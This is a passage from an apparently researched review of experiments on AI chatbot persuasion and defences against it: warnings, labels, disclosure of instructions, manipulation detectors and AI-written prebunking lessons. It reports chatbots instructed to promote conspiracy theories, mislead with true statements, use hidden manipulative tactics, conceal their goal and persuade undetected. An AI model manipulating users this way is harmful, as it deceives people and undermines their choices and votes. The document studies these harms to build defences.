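The truth had no consistent advantage except where the researchers required accuracy. In the first two experiments, people rated the chatbot that promoted the theory as more informative and collaborative than the one that argued against it, and no more biased. But arguing against the theories produced more very large changes. In the first experiment, it moved 16 percent of people by at least 40 points, while promoting the theories moved 7 percent that far.

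Requiring the model to be accurate reduced its effect when promoting the theory by about two-thirds, but left it about as effective at debunking. Part of the reduction came from conversations in which the model failed to argue for the theory, and often argued against it after setting out the facts. When it did promote the theory, it was 64 percent as effective as the standard model, although only about 6 percent of its claims were clearly false. Costello and colleagues call this "paltering", or misleading people with true statements.

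When instructed to promote a theory, GPT-5.2 argued against it in 62.5 percent of conversations and refused to take part in another 15.6 percent, and belief in the theory fell by 14 points. The other three newer models usually promoted the theory as instructed. Developers can therefore build this kind of resistance into a capable model, but users can't assume that every developer has done so.

Correcting people afterwards also worked. After the first experiment, the researchers told people that the chatbot had misled them, and a second conversation rebutted its false claims. Belief dropped by 19.2 points, to below where it had started. McGuire had similarly found that refuting an attack afterwards worked about as well as preparing people for it. But in the chatbot experiment, the correction came immediately, from researchers who knew exactly what the chatbot had said and admitted the deception,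 and a campaign using such a chatbot would have no reason to correct its claims.

In the last experiment, people also wrote a social media post about their theory and said whether they would post it. After the debunking conversations, the proportion willing to post in favour of the theory fell by about 24 percentage points. After Claude or Grok promoted the theory, it rose by less than 9 points, which could be chance. People may be more careful about what they endorse in public than about what they privately come to believe. This is only a hopeful sign, because nobody posted anything.

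### What the older lessons miss

Suppose a student knows Miller's seven devices and has watched Google's videos. She talks with a chatbot about a housing policy. The chatbot calls nobody names, and it gives her rents in three cities, a construction figure and a study result. When she objects that the policy would cost too much, it agrees that cost matters and supplies four more figures. She has learned to notice fear, scapegoating and false choices, and finds none. The chatbot may be card stacking, but she can't tell because she doesn't know which cities and studies it left out.

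Technique lessons would still be useful if a campaign told its chatbot to frighten people, and they might help people notice pressure to act. But in the petition experiments, each of the eight strategies, including stirring emotion and warning of future regret, raised the signing rate by 16 to 24 percentage points. A persuader whose audience had learned to resist one strategy could easily switch to another.

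Inoculation against particular arguments has a different weakness. McGuire's students never had to defend the refutations they learned, but a chatbot can reply to a refutation and then to whatever the student says next. Some of his students also resisted unfamiliar objections, but it is unclear whether that resistance would last through 14 minutes of conversation.

A chatbot that makes 37 claims in a conversation of about 14 minutes makes one roughly every 23 seconds, which is too fast for a reader to check each one. Even a reader who checked them all could still be misled by the true ones. It would make more sense to look up the whole question elsewhere, ideally in a source whose writer disagrees with the chatbot and has a motive to mention what it omitted. This applies lateral reading to the chatbot's conclusion instead of to a website.

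The advice in Miller's ABCs to find out who the propagandist is and what he wants still applies. For a chatbot, that means asking who wrote its instructions and what it was told to argue, which the conversation may not reveal. People's view of the speaker does seem to affect how much they are persuaded. The title of *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* indicates that a chatbot persuades people less when they consider it partisan.

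Questioning the source can protect people from good arguments as well as bad ones. Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026), in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, use transcripts from the 2024 debunking study to show how some participants resisted the chatbot because they judged it naive. One told it, "You interpret everything as sunshine and rainbows but the world is much darker." Another would not trust official government sources as quickly as the chatbot did. Both had asked a sensible question about their source, but they used the answer to hold on to a conspiracy theory.

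### Would people listen?

Sceptics point out that nearly all of these results come from people paid to take a survey. Outside a survey, a persuader first has to get someone's attention. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) used advertisements on Meta's platforms to offer people $1 for a conversation with a chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw the offer, 73 (less than 1%) made at least two statements to the chatbot.

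Chen and colleagues estimated that chatbots would cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for video advertisements. This comparison favors chatbots because it assumes that an advertisement has only 1 percent of its survey effect in the real world, the lowest guess from a panel of 12 experts, while a chatbot keeps all of its effect. The median guess for advertisements was 14 percent, which would lower their cost to about $7. Someone who chooses to talk with a chatbot may be more attentive than someone waiting for a video to start, so a chatbot may keep more of its effect than an advertisement does. But on these figures, a campaign had little reason to replace its advertisements with chatbots.

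None of these experiments measured how people voted, and mass persuasion is usually weak. Vargiu and Nai put the effect of political advertising on vote choice at under one percentage point. Voters also hear from the other side, and other activities compete for the time they could spend discussing policy with a chatbot.

Part of this case has since weakened. The 2025 estimate was based on models about as persuasive as campaign advertisements, but the newer models tested by Chen and colleagues did better. On tuition fees for illegal immigrants, the chatbots raised support by 20 percentage points and a campaign video by 13.5. The chatbots also affected petitions and donations as well as questionnaire answers, although those participants were in paid surveys too. An effect still detectable after five to ten months is unlikely to come only from participants trying to please the researchers.

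Better arguments do not win a chatbot an audience, but some persuaders may already have one. Hackenburg and colleagues note that hundreds of millions of people already talk with general-purpose chatbots each week, sometimes about politics, and that campaigns reportedly use AI to exchange text messages with voters. A company that changed what its popular assistant argued for would not need to attract an audience. The sceptics are probably right about a campaign that builds a chatbot and waits for voters to visit, but their cost estimates are much less relevant to an assistant that someone consults every day. The size of that assistant's effect is uncertain, since repeated conversations might add to one another or become easier to ignore.

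## Warning people before they talk to a persuasive chatbot

People can read a warning in seconds, and its writer doesn't have to guess which arguments or techniques a chatbot will use, as the writer of a lesson on manipulation does. Of the defences against AI persuasion that researchers have tested, warnings are among the easiest to provide, and in some of the 2026 experiments they cut chatbots' persuasive effect by about half.

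### Why a warning might work

A warning alone includes the threat from McGuire's lessons but not the refutations. In 1977 Richard Petty and John Cacioppo reported that people who knew a speaker was about to challenge their opinion began thinking of counterarguments before the speech started. A warned listener may therefore come up with some of the counterarguments that an inoculation lesson would otherwise supply.

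Marian Friestad and Peter Wright offered a broader account in 1994, the persuasion knowledge model. It holds that people learn much over the years about how advertisers, salespeople and politicians try to influence them, but use this knowledge only when they recognise an attempt. Recognising one changes what the message means to them, so they see a shop assistant's compliment as a sales tactic, or a chatbot's statistic as selected for a purpose.

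Wendy Wood and Jeffrey Quinn pooled the forewarning experiments in two meta-analyses in 2003. People who had been warned generally resisted an appeal better when they heard it. But before hearing it, people who cared little about the issue sometimes moved toward the position they expected it to take, perhaps to avoid looking gullible later. A warning should therefore work best for people who have a view to defend. It should do little for people who already know what it tells them.

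### Labels that identify the AI

Regulators favour identity disclosure, which means telling people that they are talking to an AI. The EU's AI Act has required this of chatbot providers since August 2026. Some early experiments suggested that disclosure would make AI less persuasive. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes one in which people liked vaccine messages less when they were labelled as coming from an AI, and another in which people judged identical arguments less persuasive when labelled this way. But the participants were rating messages, and people can rate a message poorly even if it changed their minds.

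In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) measured how much people's opinions changed. They had 1,601 Americans read a message written by GPT-4o in support of one of four policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. They told some participants that the author was an expert AI model, others that it was a human policy expert, and the rest nothing. Support rose by an average of 9.7 points out of 100. The AI label made a difference of 0.1 points compared with no label (95 percent range −1.7 to 2.0), although 94.6 percent of those who saw it believed it.

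Two features of the design may have weakened the label's effect. Calling the model an "expert" could have reassured readers as much as it warned them. The researchers also chose policies on which few people had firm opinions to defend.

A label also didn't measurably reduce persuasion in a live conversation. For *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Adrian Rauchfleisch and Andreas Jungherr had 1,500 British adults talk with a GPT-5.6 model about one of 60 policies. They gave the model the fact-based instructions that had worked best for Hackenburg and colleagues, including an order not to reveal its goal. One group saw no label. Another saw a card with the European Commission's "AI generated" badge for at least ten seconds, then banners above and below the chat window throughout the conversation. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points without the label and 13.1 points with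 it. The researchers ruled out a label effect larger than 3.7 points in either direction.

Of the participants who saw the label, 97.8 percent remembered it. But they learned nothing new from it, since 98 or 99 percent of people in every group knew they had been talking to an AI. Of those who saw no label, 29.5 percent wrongly remembered one. A label might still help where the AI is less obvious, such as in the comments under a news story.

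### Telling people what the chatbot is for

A third group in the British experiment saw a longer card. It said that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion, which position it would argue for, and that it would use facts, data and expert opinions. The card also quoted the instructions, including the one to keep the goal secret. Banners during the chat repeated that the chatbot was there to change their opinion. Support in this group rose by only 6.3 points, and the estimated effect of the disclosure was to reduce persuasion on all 60 policies.

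The participants' other answers fit the theory. Compared with people who saw only the label, they reported arguing back more in their heads (by 0.49 points on a seven-point scale) and being more aware that someone had tried to persuade them (by 0.71). They felt about five points colder toward the chatbot on a 100-point scale but were not significantly angrier. They wrote slightly more messages than the group that saw no card, so they did not resist by leaving early. However, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr asked participants about arguing back only after asking for their opinions. Some people may have noticed that their opinion hadn't changed and concluded that they must have argued back.

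Every participant, including those who saw no card, had read that the chat was outreach from "a campaign promoting this policy". Knowing this was evidently not enough to protect them. Something on the longer card added protection, but the experiment can't show whether it was the stated goal, the list of methods or the instruction to keep the goal secret. The secrecy instruction may have mattered most because it makes the campaign look worst, but this is a guess.

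A much vaguer warning also worked in Orchinik and Rand's (2026) *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*. They told people that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, that someone can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may present only one side of an issue. This general warning did not include any details of what the chatbot in the experiment would do. In the first experiment, GPT-4.1 discussed housing policy, using either facts or emotional appeals. In the second, Grok 4.5 discussed one of 15 political questions, and some participants were also told which side it would argue for. The table shows how much less attitudes changed among people who saw a warning.

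| Experiment | Warning | Reduction in points | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Housing (1,992 people) | General | 1.8 | 0.7 to 2.9 |
| 15 political questions (1,216 people) | General | 3.2 | 0.0 to 6.5 |
| 15 political questions (same experiment) | General, plus the chatbot's side | 3.5 | 0.1 to 6.9 |

Orchinik and Rand combined the experiments and estimate that the warnings cut attitude change by 48 percent (range 37 to 60). Adding the chatbot's side to the warning made no significant difference, though the ranges are too wide to rule out a moderate one. Trust in generative AI in general fell by 0.8 points out of 100, which could easily be due to chance.

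The 48 percent figure probably understates how well the warning worked. The chatbot argued against each participant's first answer, except when that answer was near the middle. Extreme first answers tend to become milder when people are asked again, as with the most gullible players of Bad News, so some of the movement in the unwarned group would have happened without any persuasion. A warning can't prevent that movement, so it must have prevented more than 48 percent of the movement that persuasion caused. The benefit was still small, at about two points when the researchers pooled the results in points instead of percentages, though it was nearly seven points in Britain.

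In both experiments, people who had just read that a chatbot might be manipulating them may also have understated how much their views changed, to avoid seeming gullible. The housing experiment guarded against this a little by including a decision about which of two charities should receive $100, but its main measure averaged that decision with four ordinary ratings.

### "Sponsored" books

Warnings had much less effect in a shopping experiment. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book to receive after the study, using either a search engine or a chatbot running on one of five leading models. The researchers randomly picked one in five of the books participants saw to be "sponsored". In one version, participants read beforehand that the chatbot would promote some products, and each promoted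 book had a "Sponsored" label.

The last column of the table shows the detection score, averaged over all participants. A participant's score is the share of the books they named as promoted that really were promoted, or zero if they noticed no bias.

| How the shop promoted books | Chose a promoted book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, promoted books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
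| Chatbot, promoted books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The drop from 61.2 to 55.5 percent was not statistically significant. Telling the chatbot to persuade had raised the figure 34.4 percentage points above the neutral version's, and the warning and labels removed 5.7 of those points, or about a sixth. Allowing for sampling error, they might have removed as much as a third. A modest benefit is possible, but a halving like the one in the political experiments is unlikely. Participants were also not randomly assigned to the versions with and without labels, which weakens the comparison. Salvi and colleagues ran the version without labels in January 2026 and the one with labels in February.

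Without labels, only 22.3 percent of people who talked with the persuasive chatbot reported any bias. With the word "Sponsored" on the screen, the detection score was still only 35.1 percent.

### Why the results differ

The political and shopping experiments used different warnings, tasks and models in different countries, so any explanation of why their results differ is conjecture, though some explanations have more support than others.

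Salvi and colleagues suspect that shoppers saw that a book was sponsored but did not connect this with the way the chatbot talked about it. Some evidence from the end of the experiment supports this. Participants could keep their book or take a dollar instead, and could choose again after the researchers explained the study. The share who kept the book then fell by about five percentage points, and it fell as much among people who had seen the labels as among those who hadn't. Participants apparently learned something from the explanation that they had not learned from the labels.

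The chatbots' descriptions of promoted books were on average 67 words longer than those of other books. Participants were most likely to pick a promoted book when the chatbot had attached caveats to the alternatives or described them flatly. If this is how the chatbots steered people, a label on the promoted book draws attention to the wrong description, because shoppers would have needed a warning about how the chatbot described the alternatives.

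Familiarity may also explain part of the difference. Shoppers have seen "Sponsored" beside search results for years, while few voters have read a campaign's secret instructions to its chatbot. Familiarity can't explain all of it, because the shoppers had also read a plain statement that the chatbot would promote some products.

Another possibility is that a warning works only when people already have an opinion to defend. A voter who favours rent control can recall her reasons when she hears that a chatbot will attack it, but a reader choosing between two unfamiliar novels has no reasons to recall. This fits what Wood and Quinn found. It also fits the warning that Ibrahim and colleagues tested, which lowered trust in a flattering chatbot but not its influence. That chatbot took the user's side, so users had no opinion to defend against it. The British results fit less well. Participants rated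 the importance of their issue at only about 43 out of 100, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found no evidence that the disclosure worked differently for people who initially opposed the policy.

The difference between the tasks may explain more than any of this. A warned voter can keep her original answer, but a warned shopper still has to pick a book. The researchers chose the promoted books at random, so those books were on average as good as the others. A shopper who fully understood the label could still reasonably have taken the recommendation, so a 55.5 percent rate does not mean that all those shoppers were fooled.

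Researchers could tell these explanations apart by swapping the warnings. They could show book buyers the chatbot's full instructions and give voters a chatbot labeled only "Sponsored."

### Flagging manipulation during the conversation

A warning at the start doesn't show people which of the chatbot's later messages to distrust. Two groups of researchers have built tools that flag manipulation as it happens.

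Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, tested theirs on 488 Americans who asked a chatbot for advice. The chatbot had a hidden, harmful aim related to the topic, such as pushing someone who asked about managing money toward high-risk decisions. It could use 17 manipulative tactics, including flattery, false scarcity and appeals to authority.

About half of the participants had DISARM in their chat window. After the chatbot's third reply, they saw a notice that it could be manipulative, followed by a short tutorial. From then on, a tag under each manipulative reply identified the pressure as emotional, cognitive or social. Clicking on the reply highlighted the manipulative phrase and brought up an explanation of the tactic and its possible motive. A summary, laid out like a nutrition label, counted the tactics used so far. An early version kept a detailed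 panel open beside the chat, but people in trial interviews found it overwhelming and mostly ignored it.

With DISARM, people moved 3.3 points toward the belief the chatbot was promoting, 78 percent less than the 15.3 points people moved without it (d = 0.50). They also trusted the chatbot's intentions less, at 3.5 out of 7 compared with 5.0.

Most of them did not confront the chatbot. They simply carried on the conversation in 40.5 percent of their messages, disputed its claims in 28.4 percent, and challenged its motives in 4.6 percent. People who disputed its claims more often tended to change their views less, but they may have been harder to persuade in the first place.

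The result shows what a nearly perfect detector could achieve, because DISARM could read the plan the chatbot wrote before each reply, which named its tactic and motive. No outside tool would have that access. When Smith and colleagues tried to identify the tactics from the text alone, two of them agreed only moderately, and a language model agreed with them barely more often than chance.

AI Watchdog, an animated dog beside the chat, works from the conversation alone. It barks when a separate language model detects one of five "dark patterns", or ways of steering users against their own interests: flattering them, favoring a brand, claiming to have human feelings or memories, slipping in topics the user never raised, and giving harmful advice. Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) tested it in *AI Watchdog* by having 150 Americans plan a trip to Paris and research a presentation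 with a chatbot that used each pattern once per task. The table shows how often people in each group of 30 followed the chatbot's suggestion after a dark pattern.

| Defence | Followed the suggestion |
|---|---|
| None | 71.7% |
| Briefing on the five patterns beforehand | 60.0% |
| Briefing, plus writing an example | 59.3% |
| Warning at the moment of detection, which users could dismiss | 53.7% |
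| The same warning, with a compulsory written reply | 63.0% |

Only the warning that users could dismiss made a statistically significant difference. Its effect was clearest when people chose between two real hotels and the chatbot praised the one that had worse ratings and cost more. Fifty percent of people without a defence chose that hotel, compared with 13 percent of those who got the warning. Warnings can therefore change choices as well as attitudes, at least when one option is visibly worse and the user can check.

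Two groups in this experiment received something close to a prebunking lesson. Both followed the chatbot about 12 percentage points less often than the group with no defence, though neither difference was quite significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = .073). Given the small sample, this result is mildly encouraging for prebunking. It doesn't show that a briefing is useless or that a warning during the chat is better.

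Participants could also flag any message they thought contained a dark pattern, but 80 percent never flagged a manipulative one. The warning improved their choices but did not make them flag more messages. In the video experiments, by contrast, people often learned to name a technique without getting better at judging headlines. Researchers who test only whether people can spot manipulation can therefore overlook a defence that works or credit one that doesn't.

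The detector also flagged innocent messages. In the group that could dismiss the warnings, about four of every 13 alerts came where the script called for no manipulation. The detector's task was easy because the researchers had told the chatbot to produce exactly the five patterns the detector was looking for. It would probably make more mistakes with a chatbot whose operator was trying to avoid detection.

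### Warnings and good advice

Halving a chatbot's influence is harmful when the chatbot is right. None of these experiments compared how much a warning reduces the influence of misleading and accurate chatbots, so we can't tell whether warned people became more discerning or just harder to persuade. Orchinik and Rand report that trust in AI held steady, but this is only slightly reassuring, because someone can trust AI in general and still discount everything a particular chatbot tells her. DISARM leaves the same question open because its chatbot was always trying to mislead.

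The most relevant evidence comes from debunking. In *Just the Facts*, which reports experiments on talking people out of conspiracy theories, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) told 132 believers beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds. They presented the conversation to another 131 as a debate. The reduction in belief persisted in both groups. The researchers had planned for groups of about this size to have a good chance of detecting a halving of the effect. Telling the AI to persuade without facts or arguments did weaken the effect substantially.

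On a hopeful reading, people who know that a chatbot wants to persuade them still accept good evidence, and a warning mainly protects them against weak or one-sided arguments. But warnings may instead do little for factual beliefs of any kind, in which case one would not have helped the people whom Costello's other chatbots talked into conspiracy theories. Orchinik and Rand caution that warnings may work differently for factual beliefs than for political attitudes. The wording also differed, because the believers were not told that the AI might be biased or selective. To decide between these readings, researchers would have to give people the same warning before they talk to either an accurate chatbot or a misleading one.

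### Repetition and dishonest operators

Even the most effective opening warning left about half of the effect in place. The British chatbot still moved opinions by 6.3 points among people who could see its instructions. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, a 200-word message from GPT-4o moved people about as much without any warning, although the British researchers had deliberately chosen issues on which people were easy to persuade. Some of the remaining shift may be legitimate, since people can learn from an advocate they know is biased.

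Nobody in these experiments saw the same warning day after day. People learn to ignore computer security warnings they see often, and both Smith and colleagues and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr expect that people could learn to ignore chatbot warnings too. This is especially likely with a general warning. If it appeared before every conversation, users would have good reason to stop reading it, because most conversations involve no hidden agenda.

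A warning that appeared only when a chatbot had instructions to persuade would be rarer and more informative, but the operator would have to admit to those instructions. An honest campaign might do so, even though it would somewhat hurt its reputation, but a fraudster would not. Users used to seeing disclosures might then assume that a chatbot without one was neutral. Operators could also disclose a minor purpose and hide a more important one.

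Operators may also know things about the user that no warning mentions. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) had 24 people argue with a chatbot through a virtual-reality headset. In half of the conversations, the headset gave the chatbot their heart rate and pupil size. People moved toward the chatbot's position in 53 percent of those conversations and 26 percent of the others. After the researchers told them about the sensing halfway through, participants rated the chatbot as less persuasive, but their opinions moved about as much as before. The sample was tiny. The disclosure also always came at the same point, so the lower ratings may only reflect growing familiarity with the chatbot.

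Hiding persuasion also tends to weaken it. When Salvi and colleagues told their chatbots to avoid being noticed, the share of people choosing promoted books fell from 61.2 to 40.7 percent, a much larger drop than the warning and labels produced. The chatbots had toned down the personal appeals and one-sided descriptions that might have given them away. If people knew what to look for, persuaders might have to be subtler, and therefore less effective, even if few people ever noticed the persuasion. But 40.7 percent is still well above the 26.8 percent who chose a promoted book when the chatbot didn't try to persuade them.

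An independent monitor such as AI Watchdog would not depend on the chatbot operator's honesty, but it would have to read every conversation, and people tell chatbots about their health, money and relationships. Poonsiriwong and colleagues therefore want such tools to run on the user's own device. They also point out that AI Watchdog changed people's choices without making them more aware of manipulation, so it was persuading them too. Because someone could misuse the same tool to warn people against a competitor's honest advice, the researchers argue that outsiders should audit the monitor as well as the chatbot.

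## Using AI to teach resistance, and whether the defence can scale

A lesson can give people the answers that a warning leaves out, but rumours can spread faster than researchers can write lessons. Language models can draft a lesson in seconds or teach it in conversation, and several trials have tested how well this works.

### Lessons about election rumours

The largest of these trials, reported in *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors* (Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues, 2026), began in the last days before the 2024 US presidential election. It assigned 5,432 registered voters to one of two topics, voting by non-citizens or errors in the voter rolls. In the treatment group, about one in ten people read two short articles in which GPT-4o refuted rumours on their topic, and the rest went through the same material with a GPT-4o chatbot. The control group got AI-written material about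 making a voting plan and about the voting rights of people with felony convictions. Everyone then read two real articles promoting the rumours. The table shows the effect of the lessons on scales of 0 to 10. The second column comes from the 4,385 people who answered again after the election.

| Outcome | Straight after | After the election |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in the rumours the lesson covered | −0.32 | −0.20 |
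| Belief in rumours on the other topic | −0.48 | −0.44 |
| Confidence in the national vote count | +0.16 | +0.08 (not significant) |

After people read the articles promoting the rumours, belief in them rose by 0.19 points among those who had no lesson and fell by 0.13 among those who had one. The immediate effect was small but almost the same for Democrats, independents and Republicans, so the lesson did not backfire along party lines as the home visits in Bihar had. Republicans' belief in the rumours was already about 7 out of 10, so for many of them the lesson was a correction rather than prebunking.

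The gain in confidence was harder to detect after the election because the result had changed people's confidence. After Donald Trump won, Republicans' confidence in the count rose by about one point relative to Democrats', several times the effect of any lesson.

Linegar and colleagues take the lower belief in rumours about the other topic as a sign of broader resistance. That effect may have been larger because people hadn't read articles promoting those rumours just beforehand. The lesson could also have lowered belief by making people reluctant to believe any report of trouble with an election. The trial can't rule this out because every claim in it was false. Including an accurate report of a counting error would have helped test for this.

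The researchers had predicted that the chatbot would work better than the articles. In a simple analysis in the appendix, the articles lowered belief in the rumours by 0.66 points and the chatbot by 0.29, a difference just short of statistical significance. The chatbot raised confidence in the national count by 0.20 points and the articles by 0.02, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The article groups had only 624 people, so the trial could detect only a large difference between the formats.

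One reason for the chatbot's weak results is that 31 percent of the people sent to it wrote fewer than three messages. Excluding them, along with people who had skipped through the articles, raised the overall effect on belief from 0.32 to 0.46 points. The larger figure applies only to people who were willing to take part, so it doesn't show how the lesson would have affected those who gave up. Slightly more people gave up on the chatbot that discussed rumours than on the control chatbot.

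### Does arguing with a chatbot build a skill?

A chatbot can also get people to refute false claims themselves. *Conversational Inoculation to Enhance Resistance to Misinformation* (Szabó, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested a chatbot that defended common misconceptions and pressed people to find evidence against them. When one participant asked it for sources, it replied that searching for them would be better practice. The paper often gives its sample as 65 people, but the analysis covers 61 because four failed an attention check.

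Each participant was given four topics, such as dental hygiene and binge drinking. They argued with the chatbot about one, read an essay supporting the true belief about another, and wrote refutations of four misconceptions about a third. They had no lesson on the fourth. For each topic, they then read a persuasive essay that attacked the true belief with many misused citations. The table shows the average change in certainty on McGuire's 15-point scale.

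| Lesson | During the attack | From start to finish |
|---|---|---|
| None | −2.18 | −2.23 |
| Reading | −1.80 | −0.54 |
| Writing | −1.62 | −1.64 |
| Arguing with the chatbot | −0.50 | −1.35 |

In the first column, the chatbot clearly did better than no lesson, but its advantage over reading and writing was not quite significant. That advantage became significant when Szabó and colleagues subtracted each person's loss without a lesson, to allow for some people being easier to persuade. But everyone took all four lessons, so the subtraction takes the same number from both sides of each comparison and can't change the difference between them. Some other choice, such as which outliers the researchers removed, must explain the new result.

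The two columns are also inconsistent. People gained 0.24 points of certainty while talking with the chatbot and lost 0.50 during the attack, which should leave them down about a quarter of a point, not the reported 1.35. The researchers probably removed outliers separately for each comparison, so the first column may omit some people whose certainty changed a lot during the attack. Reading had the best result from start to finish, though no two lessons differed significantly. Another analysis, which accounted for differences between people and topics, found no lesson significantly better than none. The chatbot may well help, but this study gives little reason to prefer it to an essay.

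Neither trial tested whether people could judge new material on their own once they no longer had the AI's help. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (Jaidka, Mujtahid and colleagues, 2026) tested this with about 2,200 people in the United States, India and Singapore. The test items were real photographs with false captions. A chatbot guided some participants through checking the caption against the picture, the source and other evidence. It asked for their view at each step and gave its verdict only at the end. Others got a written explanation or just links.

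Immediately afterwards, the chatbot group was slightly better than the control group at telling true from false (d = 0.10), while the other two groups were not measurably better. All three groups became a little less willing to share false items. A week later, without help, the chatbot group had lost its advantage. Jaidka and colleagues suspect that people had trusted the chatbot's verdicts without learning its method, and suggest that the experience may even have made participants in India worse at judging new claims. The evidence for harm is thin, because across the three countries the chatbot group's decline relative to the control group was about as large as its original gain, and chance could explain it (p = .09).

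*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025), a smaller study lasting a month, found something similar. In it, 67 people judged news items with and without a chatbot. Accuracy rose by 21 percent during the conversations, but by the fourth week people's unaided accuracy on new items was 15.3 percent lower than at the start. Each unaided test had only four new items, and harder items or tired participants might explain some of the drop. The chatbot was instructed to persuade people of the right answer and was not designed to teach them how to find it.

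The debunking studies showed that AI conversations can change a particular belief for weeks or months, but there is no good evidence yet that they teach a lasting skill. The 14-week course in Bihar seems to have taught one, but nobody has tried an AI tutor on that schedule.

### AI presenters and AI-literacy courses

For a short video, the presenter seems to matter less than the script. PERIL compared its videos on antisemitic manipulation with versions presented by an AI avatar and labelled "AI Generated". Viewers liked and trusted the avatar noticeably less but learned to recognise the techniques equally well. This fits the finding that chatbots can persuade people who know they are talking to a machine. The exception was the 20-second AI version, which taught the technique well at first but had a less lasting effect.

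AI can also be the subject of the lesson. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (Komissarov, 2026) proposes courses that expose students to AI's failures, such as invented citations and undeserved praise, in manageable doses before they encounter them where more is at stake. Students learn to decide whether to accept an answer, check it or ask a human expert. In a programming course with 57 students and an AI voice as co-teacher, one student let the AI design a whole application, which then failed in a live demonstration. The student called this "humiliating" and afterwards designed the structure and wrote the tests personally.

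That is an anecdote from a course without a control group, and Komissarov describes the approach as "empirically untested". Komissarov also argues that teaching students about AI's faults can't replace the experience of being fooled, and likens such teaching to McGuire's supportive defence, though it seems closer to a forewarning. Orchinik and Rand's brief general warning worked without that experience, but the protection only had to last a few minutes. A course might still do better over months. A trial could randomly assign classes to Komissarov's lessons, ordinary lectures about AI or neither, then have all the students talk with a persuasive chatbot a month later.

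### Which costs AI lowers

AI has made lessons much easier to write. In an earlier trial by the election researchers, with 4,293 registered voters and five rumours, belief in a rumour rose by 0.43 points on a 10-point scale among people who read an article promoting it, but fell slightly among those who read an AI-written lesson first. *Using AI to fight election misinformation works, WashU research finds* (Savat, 2026) reports that lessons straight from the model did no worse than lessons that people had also reviewed. The abstract of *Towards Generalizable AI-Assisted Misinformation Inoculation* (Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues) compares the method to an mRNA vaccine platform, because the template stays the same and only the rumour changes. However, experts had to refine the template first, and someone still has to supply accurate facts about each new rumour.

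AI helps much less with getting people's attention. Nearly a third of the voters sent to the election chatbot barely used it, even though they had agreed to take part in a survey. Creators with an existing audience posted PERIL's videos on TikTok and Instagram and got 78,700 views, averaging 34 seconds each. An AI avatar would have made the videos cheaper to produce but would not have brought that audience.

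Reminders have the same problem. A model can easily write a new one each month, but the organisation has to pay to reach the same people again, and some will skip it. Longer courses also need a teacher to keep a class working. Komissarov's AI co-teacher worked alongside a human teacher, who showed students when to disagree with the AI. AI could take over some of the explaining and marking, but a new chatbot would not start with the trust that families in Bihar had in the agency behind their course.

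### A worked example

Suppose an organisation spends $1 million to show each of a country's 20 million adults one short video about manipulation. A month later, a campaign spends $1 million on chatbots to change votes. The table shows the video's effect under a hopeful assumption and a cautious one.

| Step | Assumption | Hopeful | Cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults who watch | Each watches once, at 5 cents a view | 20 million | 20 million |
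| Adults who learn the technique | 4.5% (the most that the American YouTube result allows) or 1.5% (the European result) | 900,000 | 300,000 |
| Adults who still know it a month later | 40%, because the gap in PERIL's trial shrank from 29 points to 12 | 360,000 | 120,000 |
| Share of all adults | | 1.8% | 0.6% |

If the campaign pays the $48 to $74 per persuaded voter that Chen and colleagues estimated in 2025, its $1 million would persuade between 14,000 and 21,000 people. If people who remember the lesson are as common among these voters as in the whole population, and remembering it protects them completely, the video would keep between about 80 and 380 of them from being persuaded. On the hopeful figures, the defender spends about $2,600 for each voter protected, more than 50 times what the campaign pays to persuade one.

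The example is generous in assuming complete protection, since most of the trials measured only whether people could name a technique, and a chatbot that argues with facts may not use a technique the video taught. But the example also counts the video's whole cost against a single campaign, when the lesson would also help against other campaigns and ordinary false stories during that month, and a few people would remember it for longer. Even so, viewers would have to face more than 50 campaigns of this size for the video to protect as many voters as one campaign persuades.

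Reminders would make little difference. Even if nobody forgot anything, the optimistic estimate would rise only from 1.8 to 4.5 percent, and the video would save fewer than 1,000 voters. The main limit is that few viewers learn anything from the video. A longer course can teach a much larger share of its audience, but at the $4.84 per pupil it cost in Bihar, teaching 20 million people would cost about $97 million.

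The gap widens if the persuader already has an audience. Suppose 5 million of these adults use the same AI assistant, and changing its instructions would shift the votes of 5 percent of them, or 250,000 people. On the hopeful figures, the video would prevent 4,500 of those shifts. A warning inside the assistant that halved its influence, as the best warnings did in experiments, would prevent 125,000. Everyone who opened the chat would see the warning when they needed it, without having to remember a lesson. But the company that runs the assistant would have to allow the warning, and a company that had secretly changed the instructions probably wouldn't.

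These figures are illustrative, and better data could change any of them several-fold. The gap between the video and the built-in warning is large enough that most such changes would not close it.

### How an attacker can respond

Attackers have an advantage in timing because they can choose when to run a campaign, while educators have to teach people before it reaches them and again before they forget the lesson. Corrections can also work afterwards, but only if someone knows what the chatbot said.

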